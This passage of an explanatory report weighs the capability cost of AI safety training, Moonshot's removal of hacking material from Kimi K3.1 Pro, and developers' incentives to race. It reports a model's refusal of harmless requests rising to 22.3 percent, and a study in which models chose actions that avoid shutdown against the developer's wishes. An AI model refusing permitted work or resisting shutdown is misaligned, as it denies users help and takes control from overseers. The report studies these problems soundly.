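For example, suppose a model had only two adjustable numbers, with s = (3, −1) and r = (0, 1). Then s · r = −1 and r · r = 1, so s′ = (3, 0). The update keeps the change of 3 that improves safety and removes the change of −1 that would harm reasoning. This protection is exact only for very small steps, so some loss of reasoning is still possible.

The table shows results for four model sizes. The average covers five tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge, and the last column covers only the general knowledge test.

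| Parameters | Average before | Average after | Change in general knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.9 | 47.4 | −1.4 |
| 7 billion | 65.5 | 64.8 | +1.8 |
| 14 billion | 73.4 | 73.8 | −3.1 |
| 671 billion | – | – | −1.3 |

After safety training, the three smaller models handled at least 99 percent of direct harmful requests safely and lost almost no ability on average. The loss in general knowledge didn't grow steadily with model size. If the drawbacks of control eventually outweighed the gain from extra capability, we would expect larger models to lose more.

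The 7-billion-parameter model also became more likely to refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, a drawback the reasoning tests didn't measure. Its refusal rate on these requests rose from 4.7 to 22.3 percent. That matters to a user who needs an answer, but such requests may be uncommon. If they made up 2 percent of ordinary use, the overall refusal rate would rise by about 0.35 percentage points (0.02 × 17.6).

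Two other approaches also did little harm to performance. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) describes safety training for four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. On four of five tests, the models' scores changed by −3.7 to +3 points. On the fifth, TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, they rose by 9 to 14 points.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, intervened earlier by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. About 1 percent of one model's training text was invented documents in which AI systems behave well in high-stakes situations. The researchers then asked the models to choose between two actions, one of which served a goal such as avoiding shutdown against the developer's wishes. The ordinary model chose that action 45 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the model trained on the extra documents.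 On topics the documents didn't cover, the rate fell from 40 to 6 percent.

The extra documents reduced average scores on seven ability tests by 2 to 4 points, depending on when the researchers added them. Some scores fell much further, and on a test of everyday physical reasoning, the model that saw the documents throughout training scored 55 percent instead of 66. Tice and colleagues trained only one model under each condition, so some of these differences could be due to chance. Choosing the better of two written actions is also much easier than behaving well during a long task with real consequences.

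Researchers disagree about whether some loss of capability is unavoidable. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) includes inevitable loss in its definition of the safety tax and notes that a slight loss remained even with methods designed to prevent it. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming a loss. The *EvalSafetyGap* position fits the newer results better, since the measured loss ranges from 31 points to zero, depending mainly on how researchers train the model.

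None of these experiments measures how hard it would be to control a model more capable than its developers. It might be easy to teach such a model to refuse harmful requests but hard or impossible to ensure that it does what its developers want over months of work.

### What developers have held back

The clearest recent case of a developer giving up capability comes from the Chinese company Moonshot. In October 2026 it released Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model had become better at hacking as its general training increased, although nobody had set out to teach it to hack. Moonshot removed computer security material from two stages of training and kept the general coding tasks.

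Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the cuts. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the uncut version solved 90.5 percent of tasks on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, while the released one solved 81 percent. The cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but the released model was still much better at hacking than the previous model, Kimi K3, which had solved only 33.3 percent.

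The cuts limit one dangerous ability, hacking, rather than general capability. According to Reuters' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026), Moonshot describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as its most capable open-weight model of that size. The model's score on a test of coding agents was within a point of Claude Opus 5.5's. The cuts also address misuse by people more than loss of control over the model. A developer can't supervise people who run its model on their own computers, so it has to decide before release what the model should be unable to do.

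Moonshot made the cuts on the grounds that open-weight models shouldn't push hacking ability beyond what is already available. It points out that Kimi K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. This standard restrains Moonshot only relative to its competitors, so whenever the best closed models improve at hacking, Moonshot can release a model that is better at it too.

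Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own models ranks human control above capability and requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules, THE Journal reported in September 2026. Microsoft hadn't yet used the draft in training at the time, so it shows the company's intentions but doesn't show how much capability the company will give up.

People at Anthropic and OpenAI disagree about whether to release the most capable models at all. Mills reports that many employees no longer believe these models can be released safely. Some think the problem can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Another proposal is to keep these models inside the companies and give outsiders only products built on them.

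These decisions affect different stages of development:

| Decision or proposal | Training | Release | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's cuts | Continues with less hacking material | Goes ahead | Moonshot can't control downloaded copies |
| Microsoft's draft code | May guide it from 2027 | No stated limit | Models must sometimes fail a task |
| OpenAI's new safety requirements | No stated limit | May become slower | No stated limit |
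| Anthropic's delay to a recent model | Started later | No stated limit | No stated limit |
| Keeping models internal | Continues | Stops for the most capable models | Continues inside the company |
| Stopping new training | Stops | Existing models only | Existing models only |

Anthropic told Mills that it had delayed the first stage of training a recent model to allow for more security. This limited training, but a delay doesn't make the finished model less capable, and "security" may include protecting the model from theft.

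So far, concern about control has affected the release of models more than their development. Both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, so they built these models before they knew how to release them safely. Someone who looked only at public models would underestimate what AI can do and might wrongly conclude that concern about control had stopped its progress. A company can also use an unreleased model for its own research, including research on the next model. Anthropic accepts that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

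### How developers differ from natural selection

A developer can look for problems in a model before releasing it, much as a farmer can breed only from calm animals. Moonshot, for example, measured its model's hacking ability before release. The developer can also change the model it is testing, while the farmer can't change the individual animal. The safety training that Huang and colleagues used took 10 to 15 minutes on eight graphics processors, whereas natural selection can take many generations to remove a harmful tendency.

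Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit even when they added their documents only in the last 1 percent of the base model's training. After the same further training, that model chose the unwanted action 15.2 percent of the time, compared with 13.2 percent for the model that saw the documents throughout. A developer that finds a problem late in training may therefore be able to reduce it without starting again.

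These advantages make it less likely that AI will stop at the level of intelligence where natural selection would lose control, but they have limits. A developer can withdraw a model that runs only on the developer's computers, but not one that people have already downloaded. Tests can't cover every situation a model will meet, especially if the model can invent new options, as humans did with contraception. Inspection may become less reliable as models improve, if the problems that Mills's sources describe get worse.

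A species can also survive far more failures in individual animals than an AI developer can safely allow in copies of a model. If one animal in a thousand loses interest in reproduction, the others keep the species going. Every copy of an AI model has the same flaws, so a rare situation that makes one copy act badly could affect thousands of copies at once. Developers therefore have good reason to be cautious, but caution can put them at a disadvantage against competitors.

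Suppose a company expects to earn $100 million from a new model. If it releases the model now, the chance of a serious failure is 10 percent. If it waits six months to improve control, the chance falls to 2 percent, but a rival may release first and take half the income. The table gives the company's expected profit in millions of dollars.

| Situation | Release now | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| No rival, a failure costs the company $300 million | 100 − 30 = 70 | 100 − 6 = 94 |
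| A rival, a failure costs the company $300 million | 100 − 30 = 70 | 50 − 6 = 44 |
| A rival, a failure costs the company $1 billion | 100 − 100 = 0 | 50 − 20 = 30 |

The company does better by waiting if it has no rival, but by releasing the model now if it has one, even though the model is just as hard to control in both cases. Even with a rival, it would wait if it had to pay $1 billion for a failure, perhaps because the law made it compensate everyone harmed.

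Selection acts directly against an animal that stops pursuing reproduction, but a company can profit from a model it doesn't fully control if other people bear most of the harm. Some employees at the leading companies told Mills they fear executives will choose profits over safety. If those employees are right, developers could keep building more capable models well past the point where the total harm outweighs the benefit.
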